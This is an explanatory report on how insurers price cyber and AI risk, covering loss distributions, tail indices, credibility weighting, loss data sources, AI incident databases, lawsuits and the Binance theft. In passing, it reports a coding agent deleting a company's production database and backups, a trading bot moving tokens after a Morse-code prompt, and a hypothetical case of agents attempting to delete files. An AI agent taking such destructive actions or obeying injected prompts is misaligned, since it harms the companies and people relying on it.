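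The pure premium doesn't cover salaries, brokers' commissions or profit, so the actuary adds a loading. Insurers often express this loading through the loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums. At a target loss ratio of 60%, the price is $5,000 / 0.6 = $8,333. Of the extra $3,333, perhaps $2,500 covers expenses, leaving $833 for profit and the cost of holding capital against bad years.

The actuary also needs to adjust last year's claims before using them as a forecast. Some are still open and will cost more than the insurer has paid so far, and costs may rise. If the actuary adds 10% for open claims and 8% for rising costs, the pure premium becomes $5,940 and the price $9,900. The newest claims are the most relevant but the least complete. When Verizon did its study, 60% of the claims from 2025 were still open. Payments to outsiders, such as lawsuit settlements, fell from 11% of known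 losses in 2023 to 4% in 2024, but Verizon warns that this may only mean the lawsuits haven't finished.

### How much one year can differ from another

Twenty claims is an average, and the insurer also needs to know how many claims there could be in a bad year. Actuaries usually start with the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady rate. For an average of 20 claims, it gives a standard deviation of about 4.5 and a 2% chance of 30 or more claims.

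Cyber claims can vary more than this, because a new criminal gang or a flaw in popular software raises many firms' risk in the same year. The negative binomial distribution allows for this by letting the claim rate change from year to year. If the average stays at 20 but the standard deviation is 10, the chance of 30 or more claims rises to 16%. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes research that found this distribution suitable for the frequency of data breaches. The distribution would probably suit AI assistants too, since many of them run on the same few models.

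Claim sizes vary much more than the number of claims. In Verizon's data, half of paid claims cost less than $83,000, but the top 10% cost more than $920,000 and the top 2.5% more than $5 million. Actuaries often model such losses with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve.

A lognormal curve matched to Verizon's median claim and the threshold for its top 10% fits ordinary claims but underestimates the largest ones. It implies that the top 2.5% of claims start at about $3.3 million, but they start above $5 million. It also implies an average claim of about $480,000, while Verizon says the average is in the seven-figure range, withholding the exact number so that AI systems don't spread it.

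One remedy is to use a second curve, usually a form of the Pareto distribution, for losses above a threshold such as $1 million. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) does this for extreme damage from cyber attacks and uses a Poisson distribution for the number of extreme events.

The actuary combines claim frequency and claim size in a Monte Carlo simulation, as a FAIR analyst does. Suppose the number of claims per year follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 20, and claim sizes follow a lognormal distribution with a median of $50,000 and a mean of $250,000. The insurer's yearly total then has a standard deviation of $5.6 million, which is more than its $5 million average.

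An insurer with 100,000 such firms would expect to pay $500 million, with a standard deviation of $56 million. Its results vary a tenth as much relative to their size, so it can charge each firm a smaller loading for bad years. This benefit depends on claims being independent, and it shrinks when one event can hit many policyholders at once.

### The tail index

In a Pareto distribution with minimum loss m, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount x is:

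(m / x)^α

Here α is the tail index. The lower it is, the more slowly the chance of a very large loss falls. When α is above 1, the mean loss is:

αm / (α − 1)

For losses of at least $1 million, this gives:

| Tail index | Mean loss | Chance that a loss exceeds $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2 million | 0.01% |
| 1.5 | $3 million | 0.1% |
| 1.1 | $11 million | 0.6% |
| 1 | Infinite | 1% |
| 0.7 | Infinite | 4% |

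Although every real loss is finite, an infinite mean implies that the average of past claims never settles, because a claim large enough to raise it eventually arrives. At a tail index of 0.7, an insurer that collects ten times as many claims should expect the average to be about 2.7 times as high. A policy limit keeps the insurer's expected payment finite, but the policyholder still bears any loss above the limit.

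Small differences in the index greatly change the mean large claim, and few insurers have enough large claims to estimate the index well. Suppose an insurer estimates an index of 1.2 from 20 claims above $1 million. The 95% range is about 0.7 to 1.7. The mean large claim is infinite at an index of 0.7, $6 million at 1.2, and $2.4 million at 1.7.

### Credibility weighting

With only 20 claims, the insurer's 2% claims rate may owe a lot to luck. Actuaries deal with this through credibility weighting, which blends thin data with a wider average:

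estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × wider average

Z is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an insurer gives its own claims rate. In the classic version, Z is 1 once the insurer has 1,082 claims, because the observed rate will then be within 5% of the true rate 90% of the time. With fewer claims, Z is √(number of claims / 1,082), which is about 0.14 for 20 claims.

For the wider average, the insurer could use figures from Coalition, a cyber insurer with more than 100,000 policyholders. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) gives Coalition's 2025 claims rate as 1.54%. The blended rate is 0.14 × 2% + 0.86 × 1.54%, or about 1.6%, which lowers the pure premium from $5,000 to about $4,000.

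Estimating total losses takes far more data than estimating claim rates, because a few huge claims can dominate the total. With the lognormal claim sizes above, full credibility requires about 27,000 claims, which would take this insurer more than 1,300 years to collect. One year of its own losses would get a credibility weight of only 3%.

A newer version, Bühlmann credibility, sets the weight by comparing the random variation in one group's results with the real differences between groups. In either version, the wider average has to come from similar business. An insurer with no AI claims gives its own experience a weight (Z) of zero, so its price depends entirely on which wider average it uses.

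### Whose losses are in the data

Published figures for the cost of a cyber incident differ enormously, mainly because they describe different incidents.

The best-known estimate of breach costs comes from IBM's survey of breached organisations, which puts the global average at $4.99 million per data breach (IBM, 2026). The Ponemon Institute, which does the research for IBM, studied 602 organisations and interviewed more than 3,550 security staff and executives (Claims Journal, *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average*, 2026). Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) instead uses a database of more than 150,000 publicly known incidents. NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) analyses 10,402 insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, and Verizon's study starts from 69,683.

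| Source | Cost of an incident | Who or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | $4.99 million average | Organisations that didn't take part |
| Cyentia Institute | $603,000 median, $14 million average | Incidents that stayed private, and public ones with no known cost |
| NetDiligence | $264,000 average for firms with revenue under $2 billion, $10.3 million for larger ones | Uninsured firms, most insurers, and nearly all firms outside the US |
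| Verizon | $83,000 median | Uninsured firms, firms outside the US, and claims that paid nothing |

The choice of source can matter more than the choice of distribution. At a 2% claims rate, NetDiligence's average for smaller firms gives a pure premium of $5,280, while IBM's average gives $99,800. All four sources, like a FAIR analysis, include only costs to the breached organisation.

Survey interviews can uncover costs that insurers don't pay and courts don't record, but they depend on who agrees to talk. *Methodology Behind Annual Data Breach Cost Report*, a summary of a talk about an earlier edition of IBM's study, says that the researchers exclude very cheap and very expensive breaches to get a realistic average. That average is useful to a manager who wants to know what an ordinary breach costs, but an actuary needs the largest losses to fit the tail of the loss distribution.

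**Public incidents.** Most incidents in Cyentia's database have no recorded cost. The recorded costs are mostly direct, such as lost revenue or a settlement, and are more complete for major incidents than minor ones. News coverage is skewed even further towards large losses. Among 2024 incidents, Cyentia found a median loss of $28.5 million for those identified by Feedly, a media monitoring service, and $950,000 for those in its main database.

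The claims rate is also hard to get from public records, because nobody knows how many organisations could have had an incident. Cyentia estimates that a typical firm had a 9.3% chance of at least one incident in a year, but it calls this an upper estimate and counts only organisations already in its incident database. Coalition's claims rate is a sixth of Cyentia's figure, though not every incident leads to a claim.

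**Court and regulatory records.** Cyentia's database draws on lawsuits, company filings and freedom-of-information requests. These documents can give exact amounts, but what they include depends on disclosure law. Between 2008 and 2024, the median cost of accidental disclosures and insider misuse fell from about $150,000 to $6,900. Cyentia attributes this to new rules that forced organisations to report even minor leaks, so much of the fall may reflect changes in reporting rather than in the cost of a leak. Lawsuits that settle privately can leave no figure. US regulators also collect premiums and claim counts from insurers, which NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) compiles. Those totals help measure the market, but an actuary needs individual losses to fit a severity curve.

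Insurance claims are the closest match to what an insurer is pricing, but they leave out much of the damage. In NetDiligence's data, insurers paid only 32% of the total cost of the incidents, and 27% at large companies. The rest fell under the deductible, exceeded the limit or wasn't covered. NetDiligence asked 67 organisations for claims and 16 sent them, so the sample may not represent the market.

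Verizon leaves out the 45% of claims that paid nothing, because it knows only that those losses were below the deductible. This is reasonable when studying the size of losses, but it can mislead anyone estimating a premium. Multiplying all 69,683 claims by the average paid claim would overstate total losses by more than 80%.

A few claims can also shift an average based on thousands. In NetDiligence's data, large companies made 2% of the claims and accounted for 51% of the cost. Earlier editions excluded claims above $100 million, but the 2025 edition includes them, and two came from smaller companies. Those two claims add at least $22,000 to the average for smaller companies, which is $264,000 across almost 9,000 claims.

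### Are cyber losses growing?

In *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, Maillart and Sornette (2008) studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the US, between 2000 and 2008. The number of incidents grew explosively until July 2006 and then levelled off. The mix of large and small incidents hardly changed in either period.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, also found little sign that breaches were becoming more frequent or exposing more records. Pacific Standard's *The Non-Rise of the Massive Data Breach* reports their estimate that the average malicious breach shrank from about 5,200 records in 2005 to 4,600 in 2015. With heavy-tailed data, one enormous breach can raise a whole year's average, and two or three such years can look like a trend. A simple plot of yearly averages, for instance, seemed to show breaches growing from 2012.

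Incidents in Cyentia's public records rose from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024. The count levelled off from 2013, then rose again from about 2019 as ransomware spread. Cyentia attributes the early rise partly to new disclosure laws, which would explain some of the disagreement with Edwards and colleagues.

The older studies also measured breaches by the number of records exposed, not by the dollar losses that insurers cover. Ransomware can stop a factory for weeks without exposing anyone's data, and only 4% of the claims in NetDiligence's study include a count of more than one exposed record. Incidents could therefore become more expensive even if the number of records exposed per breach stayed the same.

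The dollar figures do show growth, but estimates of its size differ. Verizon's median loss rose about 80%, from about $60,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024, while US consumer prices rose 23%. Cyentia reports that the inflation-adjusted median has risen fifteenfold since 2008, to $2.9 million. That figure comes from a trend line, though, and the median of the losses recorded for 2024 in the same study is $950,000, which would make the rise fivefold.

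Losses from different types of incidents can also move in opposite directions. In Cyentia's data, the 90th percentile of ransomware losses rose from $5 million in 2008 to $27.6 million in 2024, while for other system intrusions it fell from $221 million to $7.4 million. An actuary who applied a single growth rate to both would misestimate both. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) concludes that cyber losses are "in a state of dynamical flux".

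### How heavy is the tail?

Maillart and Sornette estimated a tail index of 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the number of identities stolen in breaches of more than about 70,000. An index below 1 means that the mean is infinite if the pattern continues without limit. They found a similar distribution in businesses, schools, government agencies and medical organisations. Organisations with ten times as many employees had worst breaches about 20 times as large, so a premium that rises in proportion to staff numbers may be too low for the biggest firms.

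Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that hit at least two organisations. They fitted a power law, the pattern behind the Pareto distribution, to the number of victims in each event. The result implies a tail index of 0.74, so an event with ten times as many victims is about 5.5 times rarer. This index is almost the same as the one from the much older study, which measured something different.

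Edwards and colleagues described breach sizes with a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, rather than a power law. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* describes a compromise in which the largest breaches follow a Pareto distribution that stops at a maximum size. Henderson and colleagues compared their power law with a lognormal curve and found the lognormal slightly better, but not by enough to choose between them. The two curves can be almost the same across past losses but diverge for losses larger than any yet seen, where the insurer most needs to know which is right.

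The mean could be infinite when losses are counted in stolen identities or victims but finite when they are measured in dollars. Cyentia's earlier studies found that cost does not rise in proportion to the number of records. If cost rises with the square root of the number of records, a breach 100 times as large costs ten times as much. A tail index of 0.7 for records then becomes 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 for dollars, which is above 1, so the mean is finite.

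Some dollar figures still look very heavy-tailed. In Verizon's data, the drop from the top 10% of claims to the top 2.5% corresponds to a tail index of about 0.8. This estimate is rough because it uses two rounded figures, and the lognormal curve fitted earlier gives about 1.1 over the same range, then declines faster beyond it. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) finds an infinite mean for malicious data breaches. It calculates a premium for that risk so high that the example company could hardly afford cover, while risks with a finite mean can have low premiums.

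Calculating a pure premium from the median loss leaves out the effect of large losses. *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) uses an analysis of more than 12,000 cyber events, apparently by the economist Sasha Romanosky. The median breach cost $170,000, and an information firm had about 0.015 breaches a year. Multiplying these figures gives $2,550. In Cyentia's data, the mean loss is 23 times the median. If the same ratio held here, the pure premium would be about $59,000.

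### Working backwards from prices

Insurers rarely publish their claims data, but many US states require them to file their prices. In a 2021 paper that Henderson and colleagues describe, Woods, Moore and Simpson took the filings of 26 insurers and used a computer to search for the premium model that best reproduced the prices.

An insurer's prices can be used to infer how likely it thinks large losses are. Suppose it charges $5,000 for cover up to $1 million and $7,000 for cover up to $2 million. At a 60% loss ratio, it expects to pay an average of $1,200 a year in claims on the second million. It can pay at most $1 million on that layer, so (assuming at most one loss a year) it must think the chance of a loss above $1 million is at least 0.12%. Any loss above $2 million would use up the whole layer, so it must think the chance of one is no more than 0.12%. Prices for many different limits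 can be used to estimate the probabilities of other loss sizes.

This method doesn't require confidential claims data, but the resulting curve reflects only what insurers believe about losses and what competition lets them charge. If all insurers underestimate the tail, the curve will understate it too.

### How well cyber pricing has worked

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring advanced AI, reviews US figures and concludes that cyber insurance has been profitable, with loss ratios generally on target except for a surge during the COVID-19 pandemic.

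A loss model built from past claims can miss a sudden rise in losses. Ransomware rose sharply in 2020 and, according to Henderson and colleagues, led to the highest losses cyber insurers had yet seen. Claims from earlier years gave little warning of this. If an insurer aims for a 60% loss ratio and the number of claims doubles, the ratio rises to 120%, and the insurer loses money before paying any of its expenses.

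Insurers responded by raising premiums, demanding better security and turning away more applicants, and the market recovered. They could do this quickly because cyber policies usually last a year and ransomware victims file claims immediately. An insurer that underpriced AI liability might not discover the mistake for several years if most of its claims came through lawsuits.

Part of the recovery may also have come from insurers covering a smaller share of costs. NetDiligence's figures imply that insurers paid 83% of smaller firms' incident costs in 2021 but only 67% in 2024, though payments on open claims will raise the later figure.

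Recent changes in claim size depend on who an insurer's customers are. Coalition's average claim fell 19% in 2025, to $116,000. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Chubb's average claim from businesses with at least $1 billion in revenue doubled in 2025, from $2.2 million to $4.4 million, while the size of claims from small firms stayed about the same. At the insurer At-Bay, the average amount stolen through financial fraud rose 16%, to $285,000, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*.

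Competition may now be pushing prices too low. *Top 3 Cyber Insurance Incident Claims* (Alger, 2026) cites a report by the rating agency AM Best that US cyber premiums fell to $9.14 billion while claims rose 40%. If premiums and the average claim stayed the same, 40% more claims would raise a 60% loss ratio to 84%. The real effect could be smaller, since insurers pay nothing on many claims.

Good loss ratios so far are also weak evidence that insurers have priced the largest losses correctly. A loss that happens once in 200 years on average has an 88% chance of not happening in any given 25 years, so an insurer could ignore it and still report good loss ratios. Cyber insurers do seem to worry about such losses. They pass an unusually large share of their risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, and Henderson and colleagues take this as a sign that cyber insurers are uncomfortable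 keeping it.

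## Finding loss data for AI: incidents, lawsuits and claims

The Swiss Re Institute concludes, in a report covered by Reinsurance News, that data on AI losses is still very limited. Actuaries therefore can't fit curves to thousands of paid claims, as they can for cyber risk. For now, analysts have to combine incident databases, lawsuit counts and a few early reports from insurers. Most of these sources record that something went wrong, but few include the cost.

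### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database had assigned numbers to almost 1,700 incidents by September 2026. Each entry is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Members of the public and experts submit reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed all 962 incidents then in the database and their 4,743 reports. Only 48 incidents had a report tagged as a response from the developer, the company using the system or anyone else. The database therefore seldom includes an account from the company that knows how much the failure cost.

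Entries in an incident database can represent very different amounts of harm. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) describes entries added from August to October 2025. One covers a hiring platform that reportedly exposed the data of about 64 million job applicants. Another covers fraudsters who used live deepfakes of two DNB Bank executives to push for a multi-million-dollar transfer, but the bank recognised the trick and lost nothing. "Quantum AI", an investment scam that has run in many countries since about 2020, also has a single entry. A deepfake of the Irish politician Heather Humphreys promoting the same scam has its own entry, so adding up the entries would count that part of the scam twice.

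The number of new entries also depends on where the editors look. They added 101 in those three months and 148 between May and July 2026, a rise of 47%. But at least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in a later *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that these came from a deliberate search of local news, and warns against treating such clusters as a measure of frequency. The editors also add some events years after they happen. The May to July entries include a wrongful arrest in Maryland from June 2021.

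Few titles in that batch give a sum of money. The sums given include about $2,000 lost to a cloned voice in India, $14,000 lost to a fake celebrity cryptocurrency offer in Canada, and $200,000 in tokens that a trading bot transferred after someone prompted it in Morse code. These are real severity figures, but they share news coverage's bias towards large losses.

Researchers at MIT add severity ratings to the same incidents. In MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the reports and rates each incident on 13 kinds of harm, including financial loss, at five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Its ratings agree with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. But these levels are less useful to an actuary than dollar amounts, and "negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that kind. An actuary who treated every unreported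 loss as zero would underestimate the average loss.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, has a list about ten times as long. Its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 16,400 events in July 2026. Software scans the news for these events and labels each one an incident if harm has happened, or a hazard if harm could plausibly happen. It also assigns types of harm, such as "economic/property", but no loss amount. The entry for the German defence company Helsing mentions $1.8 billion, but that is money the company raised from investors.

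Some of these entries aren't losses. The OECD entry *AI-Powered Editing Tools Drive Surge in Insurance Fraud in the US* (2026) reports a survey in which 36% of US consumers were willing to alter images or documents for an insurance claim. Another OECD entry describes scammers in Greece who cloned a daughter's voice to try to rob her parents, but the mother recognized the scam and the couple lost no money.

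### Lawsuits

The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re worked with MIT and Testudo, a company that sells AI liability cover, to count US lawsuits related to generative AI. They found more than 700 from 2020 to 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). Filings rose 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the suits, copyright claims 11.2%, and personal injury claims 10.2%. Personal injury here means privacy violations and misuse of personal data.

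The researchers also report growth of 978% from 2021 to 2025. If all three growth rates refer to yearly filings, there were roughly 350 new suits in 2025 and 30 in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release. The count therefore probably includes many disputes unrelated to a chatbot's mistakes, which could include patent fights between software firms.

A study described by Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, covers 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright suits feature most prominently. Deployers, the companies that use AI in their business, barely appear, perhaps because they have had few losses so far or have settled complaints quietly. The study is therefore of little use to the phone company with the customer-service assistant, or to an insurer that wants to cover it. Its 249 suits are about a third of Gallagher Re's total,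 so the two counts must differ in scope or search method.

The types of AI harm that appear in lawsuits differ greatly from those in incident reports. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compares US federal court opinions with the AI Incident Database. Intellectual property accounts for 29% of the opinions, but the closest incident category makes up only 0.2% of incidents. Discrimination and unequal performance across groups make up 15% of incidents, while similar topics make up 5% of opinions. An analyst who relied on incidents alone would almost ignore copyright, which has produced the largest AI settlement so far.

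In some lawsuits, shareholders accuse a company of misleading them about AI. DLA Piper's *AI-related securities class action filings are on the rise* (2025) counts 7 such cases in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in 2025 by mid-September. These suits matter to an insurer that covers company directors, but they don't show how often AI systems fail.

### What one settlement does to an average

In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over its training data. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) calls it the largest copyright settlement in history. The settlement covers about half a million books, according to S&P Global, which works out at about $3,000 each.

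Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025) reports Testudo's figure of $4 million for the median award in settled AI lawsuits. Suppose an analyst has 99 settlements of exactly $4 million each and adds Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. The average rises from $4 million to $19 million while the median stays at $4 million, and Anthropic's settlement accounts for 79% of the total. Even with 999 of the smaller settlements, adding Anthropic's would raise the average to $5.5 million.

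Both $4 million and $19 million are poor forecasts for the next case. For copyright, a better estimate starts with the number of works in dispute. At $3,000 each, a developer that had used 10,000 books would owe $30 million. This is a rough estimate, because the $3,000 comes from one negotiation and doesn't bind any other court or company. It also doesn't help the phone company, which doesn't train its own model.

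### Insurance claims

Claims are the best record of financial losses, but insurers usually file them by type of policy rather than by the technology involved. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in the insurer Allianz's annual survey, but AI isn't among the top 20 causes in its claims data. Allianz says many AI losses are recorded as cyber, directors' liability or product liability claims, and that most insurers aren't yet set up to track them.

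Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but the gap between businesses' concern about AI and confirmed losses could also mean that businesses are more worried than their losses so far justify. An insurer could find out by rereading a random sample of old claims to count how many involved AI.

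Surveys suggest that AI failures are common but don't measure how often they lead to claims. Mills's *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (2026) describes a study by the standards body BSI in which three in four businesses had experienced an AI failure in the past year. A failure can be anything from a wrong answer that someone corrects to a major breach. Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change* (2026) reports that one in five respondents from the insurance industry had a client with an AI-related loss in the past year. The share of clients with a loss could be much lower than 20%. If each respondent had 100 clients, a loss rate of about 0.2% per client would produce the same survey result.

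### Why the counts don't give a rate

An incident count has no exposure base, so nobody can tell from the count alone whether AI is becoming more dangerous or just more common. For example, if an insurer covered companies that run AI assistants and the number of leaks doubled in a year, the insurer wouldn't know whether the assistants had become more likely to leak or the companies were using them more.

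| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 20 | 40 |
| Conversations | 10 million | 40 million |
| Insured companies | 50 | 60 |
| Leaks per million conversations | 2 | 1 |
| Leaks per company | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Each conversation has become half as risky, but each company now has 67% more leaks because it uses its assistant much more. The developer can fairly say its model has improved, but the insurer charges per company, so it needs to raise its prices.

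Wider adoption of AI could explain much of the rise in reported incidents. Reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in *TIME*. CMS's *AI's Inflection Point* (2026) cites a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher in which the share of organisations with AI in operation rose from 45% to 63% in a year, an increase of 40%. If adoption had grown as fast in the earlier period, incidents per organisation would have risen only about 7% a year, before allowing for heavier use within each one. The OECD's monitor uses all AI news as a crude exposure base, and incidents have fallen as a share of it.

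Selective reporting can also lead analysts to rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose the press covers half of all deepfake frauds but only 1% of billing errors by AI assistants. If a database built from press reports has 100 frauds and 10 billing errors, the true numbers are 200 and 1,000. Collecting more press reports wouldn't correct the ranking unless the analyst also knew what share of each kind reaches the press.

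The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to losses, because courts will dismiss some suits and others will cost only legal fees. Multiplying Gallagher Re's 700 suits by Testudo's $4 million median therefore gives a nearly meaningless total of $2.8 billion. The median also doesn't show how large the largest awards are. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that many cases settle out of court and that suits often end months or years after the incident, so the public record stays incomplete.

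For older kinds of insurance, actuaries use the payment history of past claims to estimate what recent claims will eventually cost. If insurers have typically paid a fifth of the eventual total after two years, an actuary multiplies the payments so far by five. This method requires earlier groups of claims that have nearly all closed. Most generative-AI suits are too recent for that, so an actuary has to borrow the multiplier from another kind of lawsuit. Any error in the multiplier affects the price, and using eight instead of five would raise the estimate by 60%.

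The technology will have changed by the time the suits close. If a claim takes three years to settle and companies replace their models every year, the newest complete data describes systems three generations old. Companies also put AI to new uses. Mills reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds. An insurer could not have anticipated this from claims about chatbots that only answered questions.

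Cyber security data only partly makes up for the lack of AI loss data. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) sorts 10,037 public cyber incidents by the ways an AI agent could cause a loss, such as exposing data or deleting files. All but one fit, which isn't surprising because the categories are broad enough to cover almost any security failure. The paper sensibly does not use the incidents to estimate how often AI agents will cause claims, since past cyber losses can't show that. They may still be a fair guide to the cost of a loss such as a deleted database.

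### Was the Binance theft an AI loss?

Even with good records, people can disagree about which losses to count. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, which included holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

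The theft is a cyber loss, since outsiders broke into a company's systems and stole from it. It also counts as an AI loss when a company is deciding whether to give an AI tool access to its systems, because that company needs to know that attackers have used one in a $6.3 billion theft. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* would support classifying the theft only as a cyber loss. The insurer treats AI as something that multiplies existing risks, so a chatbot that leaks personal data is still a cyber incident.

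Existing categories don't settle the matter. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, distinguishes AI as an attacker's technique from AI as a shared technology whose failure hits many firms at once. Binance's tool was neither, because it belonged to the victim and only one company lost money. A theft through a hijacked tool also doesn't fit neatly into any of the four AI loss scenarios named by the insurer AXA XL. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) lists these as deepfake payment fraud, an AI-related data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at a major AI provider.

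If every step in the theft was necessary, any share of the $6.3 billion assigned to the AI tool is arbitrary. It makes more sense to estimate how much the tool raised the chance of a theft. Suppose Binance had a 2% annual chance of losing $6.3 billion without the tool and a 3% chance with it. The tool then raises the expected annual loss by $63 million, from $126 million to $189 million. Those probabilities are invented, and outsiders would struggle to estimate the real ones. The tool's effect depends largely on whether the hackers had another way in.

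The practical solution for a loss database is to record the theft once, at its full value, and note what part AI played. An insurer that included the theft in both a cyber model and an AI model and then added the results would count the same $6.3 billion twice. The theft is more than four times the size of the Anthropic settlement, so any total for AI losses in 2026 will depend heavily on whether the analyst includes it.

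### Which losses could support a model first

Among AI harms, deepfake payment fraud probably comes closest to having enough data for a frequency-severity model. Each fraud has a date and a victim, and the amount is usually known within days. Losses range from a few thousand dollars to the $25.6 million lost by the engineering firm Arup, a case mentioned in Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*. Insurers already collect claims for stolen payments and know how many firms they cover, so they mainly lack a reliable record of whether the fraudster used AI. Alan Gray's *AI as an Emerging Tort Risk* cites a US government figure of $2.95 billion in losses to impersonation scams in 2024, which also doesn't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

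Three other kinds of loss could follow:

- **Data leaks through AI tools.** Insurers can compare these with ordinary breaches. Mills cites an IBM figure of $5.39 million for the average breach involving shadow AI, only 8% more than IBM's average for all breaches. The cost data for ordinary breaches may therefore be a reasonable starting point, though IBM's averages are much higher than those in insurers' own claims.
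- **Lawyers' mistakes.** Courts have sanctioned lawyers for citing cases that an AI system made up. Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reports that underwriters see losses rising. Insurers already know how many lawyers they cover, which gives them an exposure base.
- **Robotaxi collisions.** Miles driven are an obvious exposure base, and car insurers have long experience of what injuries and repairs cost. Operators change their software often, though, so older miles should count for less.

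Copyright suits against developers will take longer, because there are few of them, the largest account for most of the total, and one court ruling could change the value of all the rest. In suits over chatbots and suicide, the date of death is known, but the chatbot's role in causing it is often disputed. Losses caused by AI agents are easy enough to count, but companies are changing what agents can do so quickly that last year's loss rate may be badly out of date.

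Better reporting could speed up the collection of AI loss data. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes a two-track AI incident database at NIST, modelled on the system US pilots and air traffic controllers use to report safety problems. It describes the database as the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also recommends standardised records of near misses, harm and lawsuits.

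Near misses are useful because they are much more common than losses. Suppose a group of companies reports that staff stopped 300 attempts by AI agents to delete important files in a year, and that no files were deleted. If experience elsewhere suggests that staff miss one attempt in 100, the group should expect about three deletions a year, and its year without any was partly luck. But voluntary reports are more useful for learning how things go wrong than how often, since nobody knows how many cases go unreported. To set a price, insurers would need compulsory reports of all losses above a fixed amount.

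Insurers could start sooner by adding a few questions to their claim forms. They could ask whether AI was the attacker's tool, the target or the thing that failed; which model and version was involved; and when the event happened. They would also need to ask every policyholder, including those with no claims, how much they use AI, because they can't calculate a loss rate from claims alone.

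## How insurers price or exclude AI risk without a loss history

Better claim forms will take years to produce useful data, but businesses already use AI. In the meantime, some insurers price AI cover using performance tests, audits or lawsuits, while many others have prepared to exclude AI from their ordinary policies.

### Berliner's criteria

In 1982, Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published nine criteria that are now the standard test of whether private insurers can cover a risk. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025) applied them to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, written for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank.

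| Criterion | What an insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance | Without systematic testing, it's hard to tell whether failures are random |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst loss | Faulty output could disrupt services on a large scale |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and reputational damage could be large |
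| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to estimate a rate | Data is limited and uses vary widely |
| Information | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to check how a business manages its AI |
| Premium | The price covers the insurer's costs and customers can afford it | Uncertainty pushes the price up |
| Coverage limit | The limit is high enough to be useful | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
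| Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Some output is harmful or biased |
| Law | Cover is legal | Copyright and liability law is still changing |

They concluded that generative AI violates three of these criteria: maximum possible loss, average loss and information. They also call the ratings subjective.

An ordinary business use is easier to insure than generative AI as a whole. When the phone company's assistant leaks a customer's records, the company loses $60,000, or $1.26 million if customers or regulators react. An insurer could absorb that loss, and a policy limit would cap its payout for anything worse. The information problem remains, because only the company knows how carefully it tests the assistant. The company might test less once it has cover (moral hazard), and companies with the worst assistants have the most reason to buy cover (adverse selection).

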